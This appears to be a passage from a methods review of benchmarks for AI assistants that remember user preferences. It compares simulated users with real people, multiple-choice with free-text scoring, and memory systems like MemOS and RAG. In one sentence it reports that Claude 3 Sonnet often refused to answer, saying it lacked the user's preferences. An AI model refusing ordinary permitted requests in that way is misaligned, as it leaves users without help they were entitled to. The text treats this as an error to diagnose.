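The choice of simulator also affected success rates. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. That difference is about as large as the gap in first-turn success between PERMA's best and worst memory arrangements. Using one simulator for every system makes comparisons fairer, but a success rate is still hard to interpret unless the tester reports which simulator was used.

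### 31 simulators and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States work through 165 retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. GPT-5.2 was the agent. The team then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation.

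The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but worse with the four specialised models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower results to the specialised models' trouble following complex instructions.

The simulators were easier to deal with because they were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's messages. In a task about returning an air purifier, a human participant who identified himself with just "Daiki Johnson 80273" took eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o took three because it explained everything in full sentences.

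The team combined six measures of similarity, covering behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users, so replacing an old simulator with a newer one won't necessarily make the test more realistic.

Better instructions may not solve the problem either. Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to be less polite. Its calibration improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but worsened for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But the share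 expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for real people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Both teams still see a use for simulators. Zhou and colleagues recommend them for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models, followed by a smaller test with people. Seshadri and colleagues advise testers to use several simulator models and, where possible, to check the results against people from different backgrounds.

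### What carries over to remembered preferences

Simulated users probably volunteer information outside retail too, because the tendency comes from how language models write. After a poor hotel recommendation in PERMA, Liu and colleagues' simulator may name all the user's favourite chains at once, while a person might write only "not really my kind of place". The assistant would then have to work out what was wrong, so it would probably succeed within two turns less often with people.

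First-turn success avoids this problem, but a lenient simulator can still inflate it by ending the conversation after a mediocre recommendation.

It is hard to predict whether a simulator will be lenient. GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had held with the agent. Its ratings were higher than those people's for how human the agent seemed and whether they would use it again, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task. Deciding whether a hotel suits someone involves both kinds of judgement.

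For *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant, Rufus, then built a simulated version of each person from a detailed survey about their background, personality and shopping habits. The simulated shoppers tended to report lower satisfaction than the real ones. They usually made the same decision about whether to buy something, but chose the same product only about 2% of the time. With so many products on sale, the same person might also choose differently on another day, but the result still suggests that a profile isn't enough to predict what someone will pick. This matters when a simulator has to judge a hotel that its list of preferences doesn't clearly cover.

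When the same model plays the user and judges the replies, its mistakes can add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant's first reply is good in 50 of 100 conversations, and real users' brief corrections would fix half of the other 50. The true success rate within two turns is 75%. If a simulator wrongly accepts 10 of the poor first replies, and its detailed corrections fix 70% of the remaining 40, it will report 60% success on the first turn and 88% within two turns. The simulator's leniency raises both scores, while its overly helpful corrections raise only the second.

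A simulator's error can also go unnoticed. If the simulator wrongly treats the user in the Rome example as no longer liking hotel chains, it will ask for a boutique hotel and then approve one. The transcript will appear to show the user successfully correcting the assistant, even though the assistant's original suggestion was right.

The dialect findings may also apply to remembered preferences. GPT-4o took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. An assistant that misses details in what someone says could also record their preferences incorrectly. A benchmark whose simulated users all write like a language model would not reveal such errors.

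The size of the gaps is less likely to carry over. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and found that the customer was responsible for 62.2% of the failures, compared with 40.0% when the simulator played the customer. Some participants may have misread their instructions or only partly followed them. Someone who dislikes jazz doesn't need instructions to remember it, so real users might make fewer mistakes of this kind. But they might also settle for a poor suggestion, or give up, long before PERMA's limit of ten turns.

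### Checking what the simulator says

A tester can check whether the simulator's answers are grounded, meaning that they agree with the user's profile and the details of the task. Ning and colleagues read all 89 answers that iPrefBench's simulator gave to four of the assistants, checking that each was grounded and that it covered everything the assistant had asked and nothing more. Of these answers, 86 (96.6%) passed both checks. In two of the three failures, the assistant had asked an unnecessary question and the simulator made up an answer. In the third, the simulator gave a reservation time that the assistant hadn't asked for.

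The failure rate could be higher for assistants that ask more unnecessary questions, because they would give the simulator more chances to make things up. The audit also can't show that people would answer the same way. A real user might misunderstand the question, answer half of it or say "whatever you think".

If the test builds its history from live conversations, the simulated user's reactions must also reveal the preference. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked this for MemPABench, which tests whether assistants learn how users like to be helped, such as whether they want short answers. Two annotators read 112 sessions and judged that the simulated user's reactions were enough to identify the preference in 99.3% of them.

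This makes it unlikely that an assistant failed because the evidence was missing. But the simulator had instructions to respond clearly whenever the assistant followed or violated a preference, whereas real users often say nothing when an answer is too long. The annotators also judged whether the preference could be identified, which is easier than identifying it. A stricter check would have them name the preference without seeing the answer key.

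The simulated user can also reveal too much. In MemPABench, it may react to what the assistant has just done. For example, if the assistant sends a message without permission, the user may ask it to check first in future. But the user leaks information if it states a preference unprompted or refers to an earlier session during a probe. Li and colleagues used rules and a second language model to screen each of the user's messages before the assistant saw it. The rules rejected 43 messages, and all 21,093 that reached the assistant passed them.

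The team then looked for leaks that the filters had missed. Claude Opus 5.5 read 1,839 sentences, including those flagged by a separate set of rules and a random sample of the rest. People reviewed about 300 of them. They found no leaks. The audited sessions contained nearly 49,000 sentences, though, so both the rules and the sample could have missed a rare leak in unusual wording.

A user's identity can also leak information. MemPABench based its users on television characters, whom a model might recognise. With the characters' identities available, a model guessed 53.2% of their preferences correctly. With names, workplaces and places changed, it guessed 46.4%, close to the 45.2% expected by chance. Testers who base users on public figures or published profiles should run the same check.

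In a test like PERMA's, a leak filter should stop running after the assistant's first full recommendation, because it would otherwise block corrections that the test needs.

### Checking the simulator's judgement

A second judge from another model family can show whether a result depends on the choice of model. In MemPABench, Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, rated replies as that user, and also scored them as a neutral judge. The two sets of scores might have agreed because they came from the same model, so Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 score 418 of the probes. Its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the simulated user's ratings, compared with 0.85 for the Gemini judge, where 1 would mean that both ranked the replies in the same order. Using the same model for both roles had increased the agreement somewhat, but most of the agreement remained when Claude was the judge.

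In iPrefBench, Claude Sonnet 5 was the simulator, the judge and one of the assistants being tested. When Ning and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash rejudge the results, it agreed with Claude on 95.9% of the criteria. Human annotators agreed with Claude's judgments on 95.7% of the criteria in a sample of 100 runs. The human check is more informative because two models can share a bias. Zhou and colleagues found that other models generally rated conversations similarly to GPT-5.1, so agreement between model families doesn't rule out leniency.

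For a test like PERMA's, the second judge should read the assistant's first replies, both those the simulator accepted and those it rejected. Reading only the accepted replies would show whether the simulator is too lenient, but not whether it is too strict. Even with both sets, the judge can't tell how a conversation would have continued if the simulator had decided differently.

The remaining check is to have people take the simulator's place. Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing a small set of tasks that covers each subject area and includes easy and hard cases, then reporting whether the assistants still rank in the same order. For remembered preferences, the tester can give people the user's profile and history and ask them to accept or reject the assistants' saved first replies. People who reject a reply can then write the next message themselves. Comparing these messages with the simulator's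 will show whether the simulator reveals more preferences at once than people do.

A small sample can reveal a badly biased simulator, but it can't determine which of two assistants is better when their scores are close. With 100 human conversations per assistant, each success rate has a margin of error of about ten points either way, but PERMA's two best memory systems were less than two points apart on first-turn success. Participants who work from a profile are still playing a role. They can judge whether a hotel matches the listed preferences, but only the person who holds those preferences can say whether they would want to stay there.

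## Comparing multiple choice, free text and simulated conversation

In the free-text format, the assistant writes a single reply and an LLM judge scores it. Unlike in multiple choice, the assistant never sees a suitable reply it could pick, and the score doesn't depend on what a simulated user says next, as it would in a conversation. The score does depend on the judge and the rules it applies.

### Scoring a single written reply

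Zhao and colleagues use combinations of the PrefEval judge's four yes-or-no answers to identify four types of error, and a reply passes if it has none. The invented replies below are to a user who dislikes jazz and asks what to do in New Orleans.

| Error | What the judge finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-unaware violation | The reply violates the preference and doesn't acknowledge it | "Spend your evening at a jazz club in the French Quarter." |
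| Preference hallucination violation | The reply refers to a preference the user never had and violates the real one | "Since you love live jazz, start with a club in the French Quarter." |
| Inconsistency violation | The reply acknowledges the real preference, then violates it | "I know you don't like jazz, so try the Jazz Museum first." |
| Unhelpful response | The reply violates nothing but doesn't help | "I don't know what you enjoy, so I can't suggest anything." |

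Under these rules, an assistant that suggests a cooking class and a river cruise passes even if it never mentions music. That suits the user, but the tester can't tell whether the assistant remembered the preference or satisfied it by chance. An invented preference counts as an error only if the reply also violates the real one, so "Since you love seafood, try the oyster bars" passes even if the user never mentioned seafood. The published rules also don't cover a reply that both violates the preference and fails to help. Anyone reusing them should count such a reply as a failure.

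The types of error varied with the prompt. Without a reminder, models often gave generic advice that violated the preference. Reminders and similar prompts made this less common, but some replies stated the right preference and then contradicted it. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user's preferences. A single accuracy score would hide these differences, which matter to developers because each problem needs a different fix.

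*Towards Natural Personalization* replaces pass-or-fail grading with three scales. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, applies one scale at a time and gives a short reason for each score.

| Score | Preference awareness | Preference alignment | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't mention or reflect the preference | Clearly violates it | Doesn't address the request |
| 2 | States it incompletely or incorrectly | Mostly conflicts with it, or mixes suitable and unacceptable suggestions | Stays on topic but gives no useful advice |
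| 3 | States it correctly, but the advice would suit anyone | Broadly fits, with gaps | Gives vague advice, or mixes useful advice with apologies |
| 4 | States it correctly and uses it | Fits | Gives specific, relevant advice |
| 5 | Centres the whole reply on it | Fits throughout, with tailored suggestions and explanations | Gives detailed advice with several helpful ideas |

Suppose an assistant suggests a cooking class, a river cruise and a jazz club, and explains each in detail without using what it remembers about the user's preferences. It could score 5 for answer quality but only 2 for alignment and 1 for awareness.

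If the assistant leaves out the jazz club but still says nothing about music, its alignment score rises to 4, while its awareness score may stay at 1. This reply would pass PrefEval. Alignment is therefore the better score for testers who don't mind whether an assistant mentions what it remembers. A reply that asks for more information without suggesting anything gets only 2 on the quality scale, so the scale is a poor test of whether an assistant asks good questions.

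RealPref compared its judge's scores with human scores on 100 replies. The correlations were 0.88 for awareness, 0.89 for alignment and 0.85 for quality, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 2,000 replies, and its scores had correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 with the original judge's. These are good results, but the correlations would be the same if the judge scored every reply one point too high. The human scorers had also worked on the benchmark.

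### Whether multiple choice predicts free text

Free text costs more to score than multiple choice, so testers could save money by using multiple choice if both formats gave the same results. Zhao and colleagues compared the two on PrefEval, using six models, its five conditions and 12 conversation lengths. Across the resulting 360 pairs of scores, each averaged over 20 topics, they found a correlation of 0.73 and concluded that multiple choice can serve as an efficient substitute.

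The correlation is weaker support for this than it may seem. Squaring it gives 0.53, so one score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Much of that shared variation may come from the conditions, since a reminder tends to raise both scores and a long conversation tends to lower both. The correlation could therefore be high even if the two formats produced different model rankings under the same conditions. Averages over 20 topics also can't show whether a model passes the same request in both formats.

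After ten turns of unrelated conversation and with no reminder, the six models chose the right option 42–74% of the time, but their written replies rarely followed the preference. Guessing explains part of this gap. The multiple-choice question may explain more, because as Zhao and colleagues describe the task, the model is asked to select the option that fits the user's preference, which works much like a reminder.

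Self-critique also had different effects in different formats. It improved the written replies of all six models, but its effect on multiple choice was mixed. After ten turns, one model's score rose from 74% to 77% and another's fell from 59% to 54%. Zhao and colleagues found that models that couldn't find the preference often invented one during the critique and switched to a random option. A tester who used only multiple choice might have rejected a method that helped with written replies.

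*Towards Natural Personalization* compared the formats on newer models, using the same histories of about 37,000 tokens, in which users revealed their preferences gradually through their experiences. The models ranked similarly in every format, but their multiple-choice scores were high and close together, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were far ahead of the others on written replies. The RealPref team's explanation is that a model can match ready-made options to earlier conversations, but has to bring up the preference on its own when it writes.

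It is hard to say exactly how much wider the free-text gap is, because one format uses percentages and the other a five-point scale. Clues in the options also narrow the multiple-choice range by helping weaker models guess. Multiple choice can still identify roughly which models are better, but free text separates models that use preferences unprompted from those that only recognise a suitable answer.

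### How PERMA's results change with the format

PERMA allows a similar comparison for memory systems. Its simulated conversations begin with a written reply, which the user simulator judges, so first-turn success is close to a free-text score. The table compares first-turn success with multiple-choice accuracy on requests about one area, such as hotels, and on requests that combine several. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the replies, and the histories had no added noise.

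| Memory arrangement | Multiple choice, one area | Multiple choice, several areas | First-turn success, one area | First-turn success, several areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 81.1% | 73.2% | 54.8% | 30.6% |
| Memobase | 73.3% | 69.4% | 50.4% | 33.1% |
| EverMemOS | 72.8% | 71.3% | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| RAG | 70.2% | 68.2% | 46.1% | 20.4% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 65.0% | 47.5% | 28.0% |
| LightMem | 65.7% | 60.5% | 53.2% | 27.4% |
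| Supermemory | 65.5% | 65.6% | 50.1% | 24.8% |

When requests covered several areas, multiple-choice accuracy with RAG fell by only two points, but first-turn success fell by more than half. With MemOS, accuracy fell by eight points and first-turn success by 24. Across all seven arrangements, multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of about three points and first-turn success by about 23. Only 157 requests covered several areas, so RAG's two-point drop amounts to about three questions and could easily be due to chance, but the fall in first-turn success is much too large for chance to explain.

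The format also affects which memory system looks best. On single-area requests, LightMem came second to last in multiple choice but second in first-turn success. The two rankings correlate at only 0.39 for single-area requests and 0.25 for the others. With only seven arrangements compared, neither correlation is reliably different from zero.

The results of PERMA's main comparison, between memory systems and RAG, depend on the measure. Liu and colleagues write that memory systems "significantly outperform RAG", citing multiple-choice accuracy and completion within ten turns. But on single-area requests, only three of the six memory systems beat RAG in multiple choice, and only two beat it on completion. First-turn success supports the claim better, since all six beat RAG, by between one and nine points. On requests about several areas, RAG had the lowest first-turn success but the highest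 completion rate, at 74.5%.

When GPT-4o-mini read the full history instead of using a memory system, it scored 78.0% on single-area multiple choice, higher than with any memory system except MemOS. On requests about several areas, it scored 70.7%, lower than with MemOS or EverMemOS. The advantage of MemOS over RAG depended heavily on the topic. MemOS scored 23 points higher for restaurants, but both scored 95% for messaging.

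*Towards Natural Personalization* includes a small free-text comparison in which the memory system, Mem0, also did better than RAG. When preferences emerged through users' experiences, replies scored 4.29 for awareness with Mem0 and 3.70 with RAG. When users stated their preferences directly, the scores were almost equal. Qwen3-235B, which wrote the replies, also had the full history, so the result shows what each method added to that history, not how well it could replace it.

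### Why choosing is easier than composing

Multiple-choice options can make up for gaps in what the memory system retrieves. Suppose a user asks for a hotel and a restaurant in Rome, and the system retrieves only the user's favourite hotel chains. An assistant that has to write a reply has no information about the user's taste in food and will probably recommend a popular restaurant. In multiple choice, the correct option already includes a suitable restaurant, and the assistant may pick that option based on the hotel alone.

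With multiple choice, the assistant also doesn't have to plan an answer by deciding which memories matter, combining them and turning them into a recommendation. Liu and colleagues explain PERMA's results similarly, saying that picking from a list is considerably easier than working out an answer. They add that a model can sometimes choose correctly despite poor retrieval, as long as it has the most important preferences.

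A simpler explanation is that a reply about several areas has more preferences to satisfy, and the simulator accepts a first reply only if it fits all of them. If an assistant has a 50% chance of getting the hotel right and an independent 50% chance of getting the restaurant right, it will get both right only 25% of the time, so its score halves even if writing the reply is no harder.

PERMA's results fit this explanation surprisingly well. If every request about several areas were equivalent to two independent single-area requests, squaring the single-area success rate would predict the combined rate:

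| Memory arrangement | Single-area rate squared | Actual rate for several areas |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 21.3% | 20.4% |
| MemOS | 30.0% | 30.6% |
| EverMemOS | 25.8% | 26.8% |
| LightMem | 28.3% | 27.4% |
| Supermemory | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| Mem0 | 22.6% | 28.0% |
| Memobase | 25.4% | 33.1% |

The prediction is within about one point for five of the seven arrangements, and too low for Mem0 and Memobase. On histories with added noise, it is within six points for all seven. This check is rough, because some requests may involve more than two areas, and success in one area may make success in another more likely. But it shows that the number of preferences could account for the whole drop, so PERMA's results aren't evidence that assistants find it especially hard to combine preferences.

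The number of preferences doesn't affect multiple choice in the same way, because the assistant picks only one option and the correct one reflects every preference. This is a reason to prefer written replies for complex requests, since a real user would notice an unsuitable restaurant even if the hotel was perfect.

A tester can separate the two explanations by scoring each preference on its own. If the assistant gets the hotel right in half of the single-area replies and half of the combined ones, the lower overall score comes from having more to get right. If it gets the hotel right less often when it also has to recommend a restaurant, combining the two is harder in itself. The tester can also make multiple-choice questions harder by writing wrong options that each violate just one of the user's preferences.

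### Limits of the comparison

Liu and colleagues ran the simulated conversations only with GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model might write much better replies from the same memories. Their ten tests with full histories included stronger models such as Kimi K2.5 but used only multiple choice. PERMA therefore can't show whether the gap between the formats is as wide for current assistants.

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in multiple choice dropped only slightly when requests covered several areas, but this may also depend on the model. In their tests of RPMem, Zhao, Cao and colleagues ran the same questions with Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy with RAG fell from 63.0% on single-area requests to 49.2% on requests covering several areas. With Mem0 it fell from 57.6% to 41.0%, and with LightMem from 56.6% to 40.7%. These figures are averages over users rather than questions, but that is unlikely to explain drops of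 14 to 17 points.

PERMA also has a conflict of interest, because three of its authors work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, which had the highest multiple-choice scores of any memory system. One of them is also the first author of the paper that introduced MemOS. The test may still be fair, and its code and data are public, but people who know a system well may choose tasks and settings that suit it. For example, MemOS sorts what it retrieves into events, explicit preferences and implicit preferences, which fits a benchmark about preferences. An independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on MemOS's lead. The RPMem experiments don't provide this check, because they leave out MemOS.

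Zhao, Cao and colleagues also report only multiple-choice accuracy on PERMA, with no simulated conversations. The omission matters because they trained part of RPMem to pick the right letter. Its high scores show that it is good at choosing answers, but whether it also leads to better replies is untested. Other teams may use PERMA differently, so it is worth checking which half of the benchmark a score comes from.

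### Which format to use

The right format depends on the decision that the test has to support:

| Purpose | Format |
|---|---|
| Comparing many versions, settings or history lengths during development | Multiple choice, alongside a run without the history |
| Finding out whether an assistant applies preferences unprompted | Free text, with no reminder in the prompt |
| Finding out what is wrong with its replies | Free text, with separate scores for violations, invented preferences and helpfulness |
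| Measuring how much users would have to correct it | Simulated conversation |
| Choosing between memory systems | Free text, on requests with one preference and with several, using the model that will write the replies in practice |

Multiple choice requires the fewest resources because a program can do the scoring. Zhao and colleagues recommend it to testers who have no suitable judge model, and suggest starting with a few topics, a few conversation lengths and preferences that users state outright. Testers should run a sample of the same requests in free text before relying on multiple choice for a larger test. If the two formats rank the versions differently, the free-text result is the better guide to what users will experience.

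Free text adds relatively few tokens to a test in which the assistant reads a long history. In one of RealPref's tests, prompts averaged about 147,000 tokens, while GPT-5 mini's replies averaged 935. The judge needs only the preference, the request, the reply and the scoring rules, so even three rounds of judging add just a few per cent to the total. But if a memory system passes the assistant only a few hundred tokens, judging can use more tokens than writing the reply.

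Simulated conversations are the most expensive format to run, and failed ones account for much of the cost. In PERMA's single-area test of MemOS, the roughly 67 conversations that never succeeded produced more than half of all replies, if each ran to the ten-turn limit. A three-turn limit would have cut replies by at least 40% and lost at most the 17 or so successes that came after the second turn.

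A tester can also get both free-text and conversation results from one run. The first reply in each conversation is a free-text answer, so an independent judge can score it before the simulator responds. This keeps the measure of unprompted use separate from the simulator's judgement. Only conversations whose first reply fails need to continue, because in the others the user would have nothing to correct.

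## Varying how far back the preference lies

A longer history usually makes a test harder, but histories can grow in several ways. Suppose a user says they don't like jazz, and asks about New Orleans three months later. By then the assistant may have more text to read in total, and more of that text may lie between the remark and the request. The user may also have revealed dozens of other preferences and talked about many subjects unrelated to music or travel.

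A tester can change these one at a time:

| What grows | How to change it while keeping the rest steady |
|---|---|
| Total text | Add unrelated conversation before the user mentions jazz |
| Text between the preference and the request | Move that conversation to after the remark about jazz |
| Number of preferences | Replace some of the unrelated conversation with equally long exchanges that reveal other tastes |
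| Number of unrelated areas | Keep the length and the number of preferences the same, but spread them over more parts of the user's life |

Few benchmarks vary how far back the preference lies without also changing the total amount of text. In PrefEval's main experiment, for example, the preference always came first, so adding 300 turns of filler increased both.

### Same length, greater distance

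*Towards Natural Personalization* describes an experiment that separates the total length of the conversation history from how far back the preference lies. The RealPref team added random conversations that reveal nothing about the user, scattering some among the user's own conversations and putting others at the end, just before the request.

| Arrangement | Filler among the user's conversations | Filler at the end | Total |
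|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | None | 2,000 tokens |
| Normal | 35,000 | None | 37,000 |
| Long | 70,000 | None | 72,000 |
| Very long | 140,000 | None | 142,000 |
| Extended | 35,000 | 105,000 | 142,000 |

The very long and extended versions have the same length and reveal the same preferences, but the preferences lie further back in the extended version. A preference from the middle of the user's own conversations has about 70,000 tokens of filler after it in the very long version and about 122,000 in the extended one. A preference from near the start hardly moves, because nearly all the filler follows it in both versions. One from near the end moves from almost next to the request to 105,000 tokens away.

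Users revealed their preferences gradually through their experiences, and the models then wrote their own replies without a reminder. Scores fell as the total text grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, mainly for awareness of the preference and for how well the reply fitted it. They fell again when the team moved most of the filler to the end without changing the amount of text, so distance itself lowered scores.

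This second drop was statistically significant on all three of RealPref's ratings only for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B did not meet that criterion, but a model could get clearly worse at following preferences and still not meet it if its general answer quality held up. Models that rarely used preferences in the first place also had less room to decline. The significance tests leave out Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B, which can take in only about 131,000 tokens.

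The scores may drop because nothing prompts the models to look for the preference, even when they could find it. In the extended version, the last 105,000 tokens contain nothing personal, so nothing recent suggests that the user's tastes matter. A reminder raised both GPT-5 models' scores on these histories, which means they could still find some of the preferences they had not applied. A tester would need to try the reminder on both 142,000-token versions to learn whether it makes up for the extra distance in particular.

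RealPref also has no version with the filler at the start. Putting 105,000 tokens there would show the effect of total length alone, because it would lengthen the history without moving any preference further from the request.

### PERMA's later checkpoints

In PERMA, most of the text between a preference and the request is about the same user. For the hotel in Rome, Liu and colleagues set the second checkpoint right after the user's last conversation about hotels, and the third at the end of the timeline, after further sessions on subjects such as banking and music.

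Between these two checkpoints, all four kinds of growth happen together. The amount of growth also varies between questions. For example, if hotels last come up in the final week of the timeline, the two checkpoints are almost the same test. Even the largest distance is modest, since a whole history without filler has only about 34,000 tokens.

On multiple-choice questions about a single area, models that read the full history did not necessarily get worse at the later checkpoint. They seem to have handled a few tens of thousands of tokens about other things. On requests that combined several areas, most of these models got worse, and Llama 3.3 70B dropped sharply, even though the second checkpoint for such a request comes only after the last session on any of its areas, which usually leaves less text before the end of the timeline.

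Liu and colleagues conclude that models can ignore irrelevant conversation when the request concerns one clear topic, but have trouble combining information from several topics in a longer history. Each checkpoint has only about 50 of these combined requests, so the size of the drop in performance for any one model is uncertain. The drop across most models is better evidence, though they all answered the same questions and may have failed the same few.

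RAG and every memory system lost some multiple-choice accuracy on single-area questions between the two checkpoints, but first-turn success in the simulated conversations generally stayed stable. A tester who looked only at multiple choice would therefore conclude that these systems lose track of preferences over time, even though there was little sign of it in the conversations.

### Reading scores along a history

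Liu and colleagues also asked questions after every 10% of each history, including a question only once its area had come up. The table shows some of the multiple-choice results for the histories of about 34,000 tokens. The first two models read the whole history up to the question, while GPT-4o-mini answered for RAG and MemOS.

| Position | Questions | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | RAG | MemOS |
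|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 75.7% | 70.3% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 30% | 107 | 72.9% | 75.7% | 73.0% | 78.5% |
| 60% | 141 | 72.1% | 73.6% | 74.3% | 77.9% |
| 100% | 141 | 74.5% | 73.1% | 73.8% | 79.4% |

MemOS appears to improve by 12 points as the history grows, but the first and last rows cover different sets of questions. The 10% row covers 37 questions from the areas that came up earliest, and the last row covers 141. If the other 104 are easier, the score will rise even if the system's memory doesn't change. Later positions can also contain more evidence, because users keep adding to their preferences after an area first comes up.

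A score based on 37 questions is also imprecise. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error is about 14 points with 37 questions and about 7 with 141. At the 10% position, GPT-4o-mini's eight-point lead over MemOS is a difference of three correct answers.

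MemOS's score at the 10% position is unstable. It rose from 67.6% to 81.1% when noise was added to the same users' histories, and was 85.4% on the longer, restyled histories, which had 41 questions at this position. Noise and filler are unlikely to help that much, so chance probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

The real margins are wider still, because the formula treats every question as independent, while answers about the same one of PERMA's ten users may tend to be right or wrong together. A standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of questions per user and r is the correlation between answers about the same user. With 14 questions per user and an assumed correlation of only 0.05, the 7-point margin grows to about 9. Adding questions about the same ten users does little to reduce this part of the error, so a tester who can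 expand the test should add users instead.

A tester can make positions comparable by choosing questions whose evidence is complete by the first position, then asking all of them at every later position. The tester should also compare individual answers, because similar totals can result even when many answers change. From 60% to 100% of the history, for example, MemOS went from 110 to 112 correct answers on the same 141 questions. Only two answers may have changed, or 20 may have gone from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right. In the second case, the system's answers would depend heavily on when the user asks. To estimate the error in the change in correct answers, the tester can repeatedly draw ten users at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and recalculate the change each time.

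### A score of zero

On PERMA's longest histories, which average about 116,000 tokens with filler, GPT-4o-mini's results look like a dramatic case of forgetting:

| Position | Questions | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | RAG | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 82.9% | 75.6% | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| 30% | 107 | 72.0% | 76.6% | 68.2% | 77.6% |
| 60% | 140 | 70.0% | 78.6% | 68.6% | 72.1% |
| 70% | 141 | 57.9% | 77.1% | 70.0% | 74.3% |
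| 80% | 141 | 60.3% | 77.3% | 69.5% | 75.9% |
| 90% | 141 | 48.9% | 77.3% | 70.2% | 75.9% |
| 100% | 141 | 0.0% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 77.3% |

GPT-4o-mini scored zero on 141 questions. Random guessing would score 12.5%, so the model gave no usable answers. Liu and colleagues write that it "fails to respond", and note that it doesn't support such long inputs. Its context window, the most text it can take in at once, is 128,000 tokens. It scored 77.5% on the same restyled questions without the filler.

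The window also explains the earlier decline well. The ten histories range from about 61,000 to 197,000 tokens, so they reach the limit at different points. By the 90% position, three or four would have passed it. If the model failed on those users' questions and still answered 70% of the others correctly, it would score between 42% and 49%. Its actual score was 48.9%. The average probably falls because more users' histories no longer fit, while the model does about as well as before for everyone else.

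Exceeding the context window can't fully explain the score of zero, though. Five of the complete histories have fewer than 90,000 tokens, which GPT-4o-mini can read, so it should have scored around 35%. The run may have stopped after the first errors, or Liu and colleagues may have recorded the whole condition as a failure. Testers can avoid this uncertainty by counting unanswered questions separately from wrong answers and reporting how many prompts exceeded the window.

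Filler lowered accuracy even for Qwen2.5-14B-1M, which can read up to a million tokens and so had room for it. When Liu and colleagues added the filler, the model's accuracy on single-area questions fell from 76.6% to 71.6%, averaged over PERMA's three checkpoints. On requests about several areas, it scored 87.3% with the short histories and 72.6% with the long, restyled ones. The second drop is about 23 questions out of 157, too many to be due to chance alone. It fits the pattern at the checkpoints, where a longer history also reduced accuracy most on requests about several areas.

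The filler made little difference to the memory systems and RAG. Their scores changed by about three points at most on both single-area questions and requests about several areas, except that Supermemory lost seven points on the latter. GPT-4o-mini had only the retrieved text to read, so it never came near its limit, and a search for hotels can easily skip an unrelated conversation about Python or history. Filler is therefore a much harder test for a model that reads everything than for a system that searches.

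### Weeks, months and quarters

A memory is harder for a system to find when the added text contains more memories of the same kind. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called Memora that grows in this way. It follows ten invented users, such as a software engineer and a sales manager, over a simulated week, month or quarter. In their conversations, the users reveal their tastes in films, books, music and travel, log expenses and step counts, and draft documents.

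| | Weekly | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 155 | 615 | 1,991 |
| Additions, updates and deletions of memories per user | 103 | 374 | 1,171 |
| Earlier conversations needed per question, on average | 5.3 | 17.3 | 28.4 |

Each version of Memora averages 20 to 22 conversations a day, with about 16 turns per conversation. Few people talk to an assistant that much, so the quarter-long version may correspond to a year or more of ordinary use.

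Memora has three tasks. In remembering, the assistant retrieves stored information, such as a to-do list. In reasoning, it works something out, such as what is left of a budget. In recommending, it makes suggestions that suit the user. Recommending is the closest to an uncued task. In one example, a user has grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films, and a good assistant suggests *The Grand Budapest Hotel* instead.

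Three LLM judges check whether each reply includes the right current information and leaves out outdated details. If a to-do list should contain one current task and the assistant also lists two deleted ones, the reply scores one-third. Uddin and colleagues average these scores over all questions and put the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

The table shows the scores for recommending. The first four models read as much of the history as they could fit, without extended reasoning. The rest are memory systems, with GPT-4o-mini writing the replies.

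| Model or memory system | Weekly | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 45.1 | 45.9 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6 | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| Memobase | 68.9 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| MemoryOS | 62.6 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Nemori | 52.8 | 45.9 | 41.7 |
| Mem0 | 52.6 | 36.2 | 38.5 |
| LangMem | 48.9 | 44.1 | 33.9 |
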